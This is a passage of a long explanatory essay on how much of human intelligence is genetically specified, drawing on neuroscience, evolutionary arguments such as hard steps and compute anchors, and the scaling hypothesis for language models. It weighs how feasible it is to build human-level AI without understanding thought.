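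Most of the differences probably do nothing, too. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, write that of the tens of millions of mutations separating humans from chimpanzees, only a small fraction are likely to matter much for human traits. They found 1,596 regions where human DNA has changed fastest since the two lines split, which together make up 1.7 million base pairs, or 0.05% of the genome. Some of these regions switch genes on in the developing brain. If only these regions mattered, Nielsen's method would give 1.7 million bits, less than a hundredth of the modern estimates. But they can't be an exact list of the changes that matter, because a single change in a slow-changing region may matter a great deal, and some of the fast-changing regions may simply mutate often.

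A range from 2 million to 800 million bits is too wide to be much use. It also covers only the difference between humans and chimpanzees, while someone building a mind from nothing would have to design what the two share as well. Nielsen guessed that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the part that chimpanzees lack, but he admitted that people might be only a minor upgrade. Zador leans towards that second view, since he knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle missing from a mouse's. If he is right, the small difference between humans and chimpanzees is a poor guide to how hard the rest was to design.

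### Passing a network through a genome

Zador called the mismatch between the genome's capacity and the complexity of the brain's wiring the "genomic bottleneck". Animals can inherit only the behavior that the genome has room to encode. He suspected that this limit might be an advantage, because a small genome has to store general rules instead of specific connections, and general rules are more likely to work in new situations.

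Zador also concluded that most animal behaviour owes more to the genome than to clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and young raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. These examples count against Turing's picture of the child's brain as a notebook with mostly blank pages, though Zador granted that humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

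A few rules can easily describe a grid, but a brain wired as a grid would be useless for digging a burrow. Shuvaev and colleagues, who included Zador, used artificial networks to test whether a few rules could specify the wiring for a particular task. A large network did a task such as recognising handwritten digits, and a much smaller one stood in for the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of ten binary digits. The small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. It had far too few weights to memorise the connection strengths, so it had to find a pattern in them.

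The researchers repeated three steps:

1. They trained the large network briefly on the task.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the large one's weights as well as it could.
3. They used the small network to generate a fresh set of weights for the large one, and started again.

After many rounds, they tested a large network that had only its generated weights and no practice of its own.

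| Task | Weights in the large network | How many times smaller the "genome" was | Correct without practice | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92 | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would have scored 10% on each task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, the score fell to 10%, so the network's ability depended on which neurons connected to which. A newborn network played a video game almost perfectly even when its genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

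This shows that compact rules can specify a working circuit for a particular job. The evidence was weaker for the other half of Zador's idea, that inherited wiring also helps later learning. A network that could read digits from the start was slightly slower than a blank one at learning to recognise clothes. The network for photographs had a head start but then learned no faster than usual. However, its early layers transferred well to pictures of house numbers, and a simulated cheetah with an inherited gait adapted more quickly to stronger gravity than one that had inherited all its weights uncompressed.

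A factor of 3,500 is still far short of a factor of 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genome grows slowly as the network gets larger, so bigger networks might shrink by a larger factor, but they didn't test this. Their method also had an advantage that real evolution lacks, because in step 2 the genome learned directly from the trained weights, as if parents could write what they had learned into their children's DNA.

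### Whether the genome is a program

The futurist Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that people would soon be able to reverse-engineer the brain. He estimated that the genome's 800 million bytes compress to about 50 million, and that half of those describe the brain. That is 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes him as writing that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears".

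The figure of 50 million bytes is hard to justify by compression, because lossless DNA compression programs usually shrink human DNA by only about a fifth. A better argument gives a similar number. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection is preserving about 8% of the human genome, which suggests that most of the rest could change without harm. That 8% is about 60 million of the genome's 750 million bytes.

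PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, had a more basic objection. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), he wrote that the genome is the data, not the program. The program is development, in which billions of cells signal to one another and respond to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply. Its sequence doesn't reveal this function, so biologists had to find out by experiment how it acts on other proteins. The same is true of every protein in the brain.

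Kurzweil answered that he had argued only that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment, and had never proposed building a brain from its DNA. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that the information present at the start of a process doesn't limit the complexity of the result if other things add information along the way. He wrote that you can't tell how much information went into Microsoft Word by counting the transistors in an Intel chip.

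A genome is a short description only if there is already an egg that can read it, just as a Python program is short only if Python is already installed. How much this matters depends on what is needed besides the genome and how much information each of those ingredients adds.

The physical laws that govern how proteins fold and cells stick together can be written down briefly, so including them barely raises the limit on the description's length. But working out their consequences for billions of cells would take an enormous amount of computing, which makes it much less likely that anyone could run such a description.

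An egg may also pass some structure from mother to child that DNA doesn't encode, since cells come only from other cells. Nobody knows how many bits this amounts to. But to carry the brain's wiring diagram, an egg would have to store about 600,000 times as much information as its DNA does, and biologists know of no mechanism that could do this.

The brain's complexity could also come from experience. The neurologist Steven Novella argued in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs light to organise itself, and the language areas need speech, so he sided more with Myers. He is right about development, but children grow up in very different places and nearly all of them learn to see, talk and reason, which limits how much experience can be adding to the basic design. These abilities can't depend on the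 details of any one childhood, only on what almost every childhood includes, such as objects with edges and people who speak. Developers can supply a good deal of that in recordings.

The genome's size therefore limits the description length of only what people don't learn, plus an unknown amount for the information the egg contributes. It doesn't support Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code, because those lines would be in a language with a living cell and the laws of chemistry built in. A programmer without those might need far more lines to get the same result, or might find a different design that needs fewer.

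Even a figure of 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, would not settle whether the mind relies on one principle or many tools. The small network that produced a digit reader with 94% accuracy had 1,973 weights, which take up about 32,000 bits at 16 bits each. 200 million bits have room for 6,000 circuits of that size, so the kind of mind Minsky described, with a great many specialised parts, would fit easily.

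### A uniform cortex

Most of the case that the brain is simple, rather than equipped with thousands of inborn circuits, comes from the neocortex. This is the folded outer sheet of the brain that people use for seeing, planning and language. Its neurons lie in about six layers, and their arrangement looks broadly similar from one area to the next. In 1978 the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex carries out the same basic operation. On this view, the visual cortex deals with vision because its input comes from the eyes.

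Kurzweil relied on this idea too, and said a basic pattern-recognising module repeats about a billion times across the cortex. Myers accepted the repetition but compared the neurons to snowflakes, which share a plan but are all different. Novella added that each copy has its own connections to other regions, and that nobody knows how much information those connections contain. Neither point refutes Mountcastle. The copies may differ because they have learned different things, as two language models with the same architecture do.

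In the best-known test, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets. They damaged the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex, and one of the areas where fibres from the eye normally end. Some of those fibres then grew into the auditory pathway, so signals from the eye reached the auditory cortex.

In an ordinary visual cortex, neighbouring groups of neurons respond to edges at different angles, and together they form an orderly map of those angles. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed a similar but less orderly map. In a related experiment, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a reward when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. When the researchers then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for lights.

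As Nielsen points out, these tests measured only basic vision. A ferret that notices a flash may be unable to recognise another ferret. The surgery also took place soon after birth, so the result provides little evidence about adult brains. Still, a circuit built only for sound would be unlikely to produce a map of angles once it received visual input.

In 2015 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, included these experiments in a larger theory of the brain as a "universal learning machine". According to him, people are born with machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and they learn everything else. He also cited blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and process the echoes partly in what would normally be visual cortex. If he is right, a general learning method with the right data should produce much the same abilities,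 which is close to what step 3 requires.

Critics asked why the same brain areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and why damage to one of them can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces. Cannell answered that an area's job depends on where its inputs arrive, which is much the same in everyone, and that damage destroys whatever the area has learned. These answers are reasonable, but his estimate that 99.999% of the adult mind is learned is less well supported. If the inborn part took 200 million bits, the learned part would have to take 20 trillion, and nobody has measured how much information the learned part holds.

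In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer re-examined ten classic findings that seemed to show one part of the brain taking on a new function. They argued that these findings instead show the brain strengthening abilities that the area already had. For example, when a monkey loses a finger, the patch of cortex for that finger starts responding to the neighbouring fingers, which looks like a takeover. But when Makin's group numbed a finger in human volunteers, they found that its patch had already been receiving signals from the neighbouring fingers.

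For the ferrets, this means that the auditory cortex may have been suited to finding patterns in visual input before it received any. That would weaken the claim that data alone determines what a piece of cortex becomes. It would do less to weaken Mountcastle's claim that cortical areas share a common design from the start. Similarly, visual cortex may be good at locating things whichever sense the information comes from, in which case its role hasn't changed much in blind echolocators.

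### Thousands of cell types

The brain looks much less uniform when its cells are sorted. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published an atlas of more than 3 million cells from about 100 places in the adult human brain. They grouped the cells by which genes were active and found 461 broad types and 3,313 finer ones.

The count of 3,313 kinds of cell depends on how finely one sorts them, and the variety isn't evenly spread. In the atlas, neurons are especially diverse in the midbrain and hindbrain, old structures beneath the cortex that control things like breathing, sleep and reflexes. A learning machine made of one repeated module shouldn't need so many kinds of cell, but this distribution is what one would expect if the cortex were fairly uniform and the specialised circuits were mostly elsewhere.

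Individual neurons are also much more complicated than the units in an artificial network. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) trained artificial networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. They needed networks with five to eight layers. When they removed one kind of receptor from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

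If it takes a whole network to imitate one cell, a brain of 100 billion cells may be doing much more than its wiring diagram suggests. But imitating a cell exactly is a stricter test than performing its function. For example, it is easy to write a program that adds, even though simulating the electrical currents in a pocket calculator is very hard.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, draw the same line between details that limit which methods a brain can use and details that only help it use them. In a computer, the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but doesn't limit which programs the chip can run, whereas the amount of memory does. They think surprisingly few biological details limit the brain's methods. Two that do, in their view, are that neurons can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. Artificial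 networks with these two restrictions often develop units that respond much as real neurons do, including the "grid cells" that help a rat keep track of where it is.

They guess that the branching shape of neurons, the source of much of the rat cell's complexity, usually matters less. They admit the case is "a long way from substantiated". Most of their examples concern navigation and memory, where researchers know roughly what the brain computes. Researchers often don't know this for vision and language.

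### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has a theory consistent with both the uniform cortex and the thousands of cell types. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), he describes the neocortex as "a big uniform-ish machine" that learns to predict its inputs and to choose actions that bring rewards. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that helps regulate hunger and hormones, contain many specific circuits that evolution shaped one by one. These circuits determine what counts as a reward and direct attention to things worth learning about, such as the sound of speech.

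Byrnes agrees with Myers that living tissue may be close to impossible to understand in detail. One of his examples is a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson designed in 1996 using simulated evolution. The circuit worked, but it relied on physical quirks of the chip and behaved differently on another chip of the same model. Biologists face a similar difficulty with the roughly thirty neurons that control the rhythm of a lobster's stomach. After decades of work, and with a complete map of the neurons' connections, they still can't fully explain how the neurons control that rhythm.

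Those neurons produce a steady rhythm, though, and Byrnes can produce one with a line of Python. He argues that the same holds for the cortex. If a circuit there does something useful, people should be able to work out what it does and why it helps, then write their own code for it without knowing how the cells do it. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a microscopic worm, because researchers know what they want from intelligence, such as conversation and invention, while any quirk of a worm's neurons might be an accident or might save its life once in five generations.

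Byrnes is less hopeful about the steering circuits, because an instinct might have helped human ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, leaving no neat account of what it is for. This division fits the evidence from the atlas well, although Byrnes called his confidence about the cortex a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries. In his 2025 "Foom & Doom" posts, he went further and argued that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet and that language models don't have.

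Byrnes supports the accident argument only in part. In his view, builders don't need to understand brain tissue, but they do need to understand what each part of the learning system does, so they would be unlikely to build one without noticing. They would be more likely to leave something out by mistake. He thinks people differ from rats partly in having a complicated set of social instincts, and that a machine could match human intelligence without them. A team that copied only the learning system could build a machine as clever as a person but with no inborn reason to care about anyone.

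## What follows from evolution having produced intelligence without design

Byrnes expects builders to need to know what each part of a learning system does, but natural selection produced such a system without that knowledge. Genes mutated at random, animals with useful mutations left more offspring, and more than half a billion years after nervous systems first appeared, this process had produced human intelligence. This is the best support for step 3 of the accident argument, because it proves that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it.

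The philosopher David Chalmers gave a short version of the argument from evolution to AI:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process.
2. If evolution could do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.
3. So people will probably build human-level AI before long.

Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight. Long before any person flew, birds, bats and insects had shown that things heavier than air can fly.

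*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that premise 2 contains two separate claims. The first is that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. The second is that engineers can match whatever evolution achieves without such luck, either because they are good at solving problems or because they can run a process like evolution on a computer. A defender who relies on the engineers' skill needs evidence of it from somewhere other than evolution. If engineers could solve even problems that evolution can't, the argument wouldn't need evolution at all.

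### A billion planets

It seems natural to infer that evolution didn't need much luck, since it succeeded on the one planet we know well. To see what is wrong with this, suppose that a billion planets have life, and compare two hypotheses with invented numbers:

| | Intelligence is easy to evolve | Intelligence is hard to evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Share of living planets that produce it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million |
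| Civilisations that result | 100 million | 10 |
| Chance of finding one on a planet picked at random | 10% | 0.000001% |
| Chance that a civilisation finds its own planet produced intelligence | 100% | 100% |

If a space probe landed on a planet picked at random and found a civilisation, that would be powerful evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because the discovery is ten million times as likely if it does. People, unlike the probe, could only have found themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. The same is true of the ten civilisations in the hard universe, so a philosopher in any of them could make Chalmers' argument and be badly wrong about the odds.

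This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom's version of the hard hypothesis is far more extreme than the one in the table, with one success in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ living planets. Even then, every civilisation that existed would look back on an unbroken line of successful ancestors.

Some philosophers think our existence does favour the easy hypothesis. The reasoning so far relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from the observers who exist. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person's own existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. The easy universe has 100 million civilisations and the hard one has ten, so someone who accepts this and began with even odds would favour the easy universe by ten million to one, as the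 probe's owners would.

That is a very strong conclusion to reach without any evidence from evolutionary history. The Self-Indication Assumption also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom don't try to settle the dispute. Anyone who doubts that the question can be answered without historical evidence has to look at how evolution happened, particularly at facts that observers were not bound to find.

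### Crows and octopuses

Human existence doesn't guarantee that echolocation evolved here, because people could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins. Suppose echolocation arises either on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Finding it here multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis over the first by 100. The same reasoning applies to clever animals outside the human lineage.

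Evolution got from simple nervous systems to flexible learning several times, which makes it unlikely that this step needed extraordinary luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Its other descendants include earthworms. Yet octopuses have large nervous systems for their size, remember what they learn and use tools. The line that led to crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

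The evidence has two gaps. First, all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes, for instance, have evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Second, no crow or octopus has reached human-level intelligence. Their brains may work in a way that can't be extended much further, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess but be no use for anything else.

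The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from reaching it, so the fact that only one has done so is weaker evidence that it is hard to evolve than it seems. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives before our species took over the niche. They mention the Neanderthals, though researchers still dispute whether modern humans drove them to extinction.

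### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to use the timing of human evolution to estimate how likely intelligence is to evolve. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and the Sun's stable life is about 10 billion, so people appeared roughly halfway through. Carter saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, people should have found themselves on a younger planet, so he concluded that it is much longer. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, and the few that did would tend to do so late. He explained the long wait by proposing that evolution has to get through one or more "hard steps", each of which would usually take more time than a planet has.

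The time evolution spent on a hard step is almost no evidence of how hard the step was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from Robin Hanson in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the people who succeed. Those people will have spent about 12 to 18 minutes on a lock that takes a million years to pick on average, and about as long on one that takes ten hours.

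The time left over at the end is more informative, because it limits how many hard steps there were. If there are n of them, and evolution completes them all at some point in the habitable period, then:

chance of finishing within a fraction f of the period = fⁿ

Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun stayed stable, but later models predict only a little over a billion more habitable years. On that estimate, people arrived about 80% of the way through the habitable period. The chance of arriving that early or earlier is 51% with three hard steps, 21% with seven and about 1% with twenty. Carter considered a higher count than he had before in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The timing is consistent with a few hard steps but not with hundreds.

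The same model makes it unlikely that more than one hard step happened in a short stretch of time. The human line split from the chimpanzees' about six million years ago. If there were seven hard steps and the last one produced people, the chance that any of the other six also happened in those six million years is under 1%. One hard step could still have happened in that time, and Carter's original candidates included a final breakthrough in the brain.

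Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each looks improbable because it seems to have happened only once, but similar events may have left no trace. For example, the ancestor of plants and many algae acquired its light-harvesting machinery by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three living species of *Paulinella* are known to have this machinery, compared with half a million species of land plants. If this lineage had evolved and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know.

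They also suggest that people arrived so late because the air had too little oxygen for most of the Earth's history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% of today's oxygen level. The air probably did not reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago, so people could have lived here for only the last 9% of the planet's history. Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it.

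Their alternative helps the argument from evolution, because engineers don't have to wait for oxygen levels to rise. On that alternative, if the period suitable for people began 400 million years ago and will last another billion years, people arrived less than a third of the way through it. The chance of arriving that early is 29% if one hard step had to happen within the period, 8% if there were two, and 2% if there were three. So the later stages of brain evolution probably included few hard steps, although one would not be very surprising.

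The timing of evolution on Earth can't rule out every kind of luck. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets but nearly always take a form that can't develop into a human-level brain, and that this first form then crowds out any better one. Most planets would never produce human-level intelligence, and the rare ones that did would show no suspicious delay. The intelligence of octopuses and crows wouldn't rule this out either, since they inherited the same lucky form of nervous system as people. This possibility matters less for AI than it might. Language models have kept improving as developers made them larger, so engineers already have at least one design that can be improved a great deal.

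### The cost of running evolution again

Even if evolution needed no special luck, it had a planet to work with and hundreds of millions of years. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing this represents. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, wanted to know how much it would take to train a transformative AI system, and used several biological comparisons. Her "evolution anchor" is the computing done by all the nervous systems since the first neurons appeared:

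10²¹ animals × 10⁴ calculations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ calculations

The typical animal in this sum is a tiny worm. Worms are so numerous that larger brains hardly affect the total. Scott Alexander checked this simplification and accepted it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate based on insects. They supposed that a computer had to simulate a billion years of evolution in a single year, and found that it would have to do between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Multiplying by the number of seconds in a year makes their figures comparable with Cotra's:

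| | Total calculations |
|---|---|
| Grok 4, a language model from 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra's estimates based on neural networks | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom's range | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

The research group Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, and finds that the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ calculations. The evolution anchor is 40 trillion times as much, and reaching it would take almost twenty more years of growth at the same pace.

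The anchor could be too low. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that it covers the animals' neurons but not the world they lived in. Animals evolved among real oceans, weather and predators, which a programmer would have to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom think that a much simpler artificial world would probably be enough, and might be better if its designers filled it with problems that reward reasoning. The anchor also assumes that Earth was not unusually lucky to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, a programmer should expect to repeat the process about a million times, which would take 10⁴⁷ calculations.

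There are also strong reasons to think the anchor far overestimates what engineers need. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of the selection was for other things, such as immune systems, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this waste might reduce the computing needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵, but that they have no good way to tell which. Training a neural network is also a more efficient kind of search, because it calculates which way to adjust each weight, while natural selection depends on which animals survive and breed. Engineers also keep improving their methods. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the amount that developers can get from a given quantity of computing has roughly tripled each year, while Cotra had expected annual gains of about 30%.

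The argument therefore doesn't require anyone to rerun evolution. But without a rerun, it rests on the claim that engineers can search much more efficiently than evolution did. The evidence for that claim comes from AI research and can't come from evolution.

### A small change to an ape's brain

Another argument from evolution is based on how much had to change for apes to become human. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec called abstract thought a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old. If evolution added it in so short a time, it can't have needed much new machinery. Scott Alexander has made a similar point about slow, deliberate reasoning. He thinks the few million years since our line split from the chimpanzees' were too short for evolution to invent a new kind of intelligence, and notes that humans have no new brain lobe to house one.

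The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel provided some of the best evidence for this view. She dissolves brains into an even soup and counts the cell nuclei in samples of it. She found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect of a monkey's brain enlarged to human size, and in 2009 she described it as a scaled-up primate brain. Rodent brains scale differently because their neurons get bigger as the brain does. She calculated that a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms.

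AI developers also rely on scaling, which means using more computing power, data and weights while keeping the method much the same. If evolution turned an ape into a person mostly by enlarging the brain, developers might get from a limited system to a human-level one without a new idea, and perhaps without expecting it. This would support the accident argument well, but there are three reasons for caution.

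The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago. That is about 300,000 generations, which left little time for elaborate new circuits to evolve, and the genetic differences between the two species also suggest that the change was small. But a small change can still be very unlikely, and the short time doesn't show that this one was easy to find. As the lock example showed, even a nearly impossible step looks quick to observers who exist only because it happened.

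Brains can also look alike and differ in something important. In the interview AI Impacts published in 2019, Hanson gave the example of a 100,000-line program in which 100 lines do 90% of the work. In a brain, where everything runs at once, those 100 lines would take up 90% of the volume. Someone studying the tissue would find one simple thing nearly everywhere and could miss the other 99,900 lines. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) makes a related point about differences between people. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank may crawl along, but an afternoon's work could make it the fastest car in the yard, because almost all the design is already there. A car that is slow because its design is poor would need much more work. The comparison is imperfect because an ape isn't a broken human, but it is a good reason not to judge the difficulty of a design by how similar two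 brains look.

Finally, Moravec's argument implies that human-level reasoning is a small step for a builder who already has an animal's ability to see, move and cope with the world. AI developers didn't start with those abilities. Language models could write passable essays long before any robot could find its way through a forest and feed itself. Any abilities these models still lack may be among those that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce.

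### What culture added

Hanson also told AI Impacts that human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzees' brains, but he didn't think their larger size explains human success. In his view, a person without culture isn't much cleverer than a chimpanzee, and humans differ from chimpanzees because they can pass on what they learn, so each generation starts with the discoveries of the last. This took several modest improvements, such as watching others more closely, copying what they do, controlling the hands more finely and making more distinct sounds. Once these abilities passed a threshold, culture could build on itself.

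The writer Magnus Vinding argues along the same lines in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020). He points out that chimpanzees beat people at some tasks, including certain tests of working memory. In his view, the large differences are symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next. Both developed over thousands of years among people whose brains were probably not very different from ours. Early humans had roughly the same potential to learn physics as students today, but they had nobody to teach them.

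Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes still didn't learn to hold a conversation. Their brains must lack something that makes culture easy to absorb, as Hanson accepts. A larger brain may be part of what took human ancestors over his threshold, so his view is compatible with Herculano-Houzel's. The dispute is about how much of an educated adult's ability comes from the brain and how much from culture passed down by earlier generations.

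If a modestly larger brain explains the gap between apes and people, a modestly better AI system might also leave the others far behind, and its makers might get little warning. Vinding thinks this very unlikely, because a species can go from no language to language only once, and machines will enter a world that already has science and books. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that most of what an animal learned died with it until culture let people keep this knowledge, which sped up progress enormously, and that AI developers have no comparable gain available. That may be too confident. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so much of what it figures out on one job is lost to the next. If developers found a good way to keep and share that knowledge, they might get a similar speedup.

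The culture explanation also helps explain how developers could reach human-level AI without repeating evolution. They don't have to wait for a machine to invent arithmetic or farming, because people have written down how to do both. But a language model's success is poor evidence that human intelligence was easy to evolve, because the model learns from text that people could write only after that intelligence had evolved.

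## Whether language models reproduce human thought or only its results

Language models learn from text that people wrote, but by late 2026 they were solving problems that no person had solved. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in any number of dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

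Models have made similar progress in physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a leading expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its correct answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests reasoning in many academic subjects, the best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues described the test in January 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, though that model could use tools.

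None of these results shows how a model gets its answers. That matters for step 2 of the accident argument, which is about the human mind, because language models are evidence for it only if they work at least roughly as people do. It doesn't matter for step 3, which is only about whether people can build such a machine without understanding thought.

### The scaling hypothesis

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that a simple method might be enough to reproduce human thought. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, which was 117 times as large as GPT-2 but had much the same design. After seeing a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could unscramble anagrams or do short sums, although nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks.

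According to the strong scaling hypothesis, as Gwern put it, developers need only find a design that they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly to any data, then train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour would appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks. Gwern attributed to the AI company DeepMind a weaker hypothesis that size helps, but that researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one at a time.

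Gwern's argument for the strong version starts from a model's average surprisal, measured in bits per character of text. As training goes on, it falls roughly like this:

| What the model has picked up | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Spelling, punctuation and plurals | 3 to 4 |
| Which words turn up near each other | just under 3 |
| Sentences that begin to make sense | about 2 |
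| Text that sounds human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| A person doing the same task | about 0.7 |

A language model's early gains in predicting text are large and need no intelligence, while later gains are tiny and need a great deal of it. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things", any reader would notice that "he" is wrong, yet a model that guesses such pronouns at random loses less than 0.02 bits per character. To close the remaining gap with people, a model would have to get thousands of rare things right, such as what happens to ice cream in a freezer or which dinner guest is deceiving which.

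A network could memorise sums instead of learning to add. Memorising is quicker at first, but no network has room for every sum that might come up in its training text, so at some point adding becomes the most compact way to predict them.

Gwern admitted that this argument had long seemed to him like a magic trick. A perfect predictor of human text would have to be intelligent, but training might never get close to one. It might need more text than exists, or the network might spend its whole capacity on surface details. Solomonoff's ideal predictor has the same problem, since it is short and perfect and nobody can run it. What changed Gwern's mind was measurement. OpenAI's results fitted a simple formula, in which the error is again an average surprisal and C is the amount of computing used in training:

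error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Ten times as much computing lowers the error by about 10%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by 28%. The formula relating the two held over several orders of magnitude, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. But the formula predicts only the error, and when Gwern asked what a model with a given error would be able to do, the answer was "I don't know".

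The hypothesis looks much better in 2026 than most researchers expected in 2020. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (Transformer, July 2026) reported little hard evidence that bigger models would soon stop improving. But the models of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than size, so their success is not a clean test of the strong version.

### What developers added to prediction

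GPT-3 used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer's attention heads give it direct access to any earlier token in the passage, while older recurrent networks processed one token at a time and carried forward a running summary. Gwern thought recurrent networks would probably have worked too, but less efficiently. If so, the transformer was more an improvement in efficiency than a discovery about thinking.

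Developers next added training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kinds they like. This mostly changes how the model expresses what it already knows.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with definite answers that can be checked, such as proofs or pieces of code. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a program checks the result. If the answer is right, training makes the steps that led to it more likely in future. The news site Transformer credits this kind of trial and error with much of the recent progress in reasoning, programming and computer use, although most of what models know still comes from predicting text.

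Prediction alone did not produce the results of late 2026, so those results don't prove that it could. But none of the additions required a theory of how people think. For each one, developers chose a score and let training find weights that raised it, as step 3 describes. Gwern expected something similar in 2020, imagining a much larger transformer as the backbone of a system that learned by trial and error on thousands of tasks.

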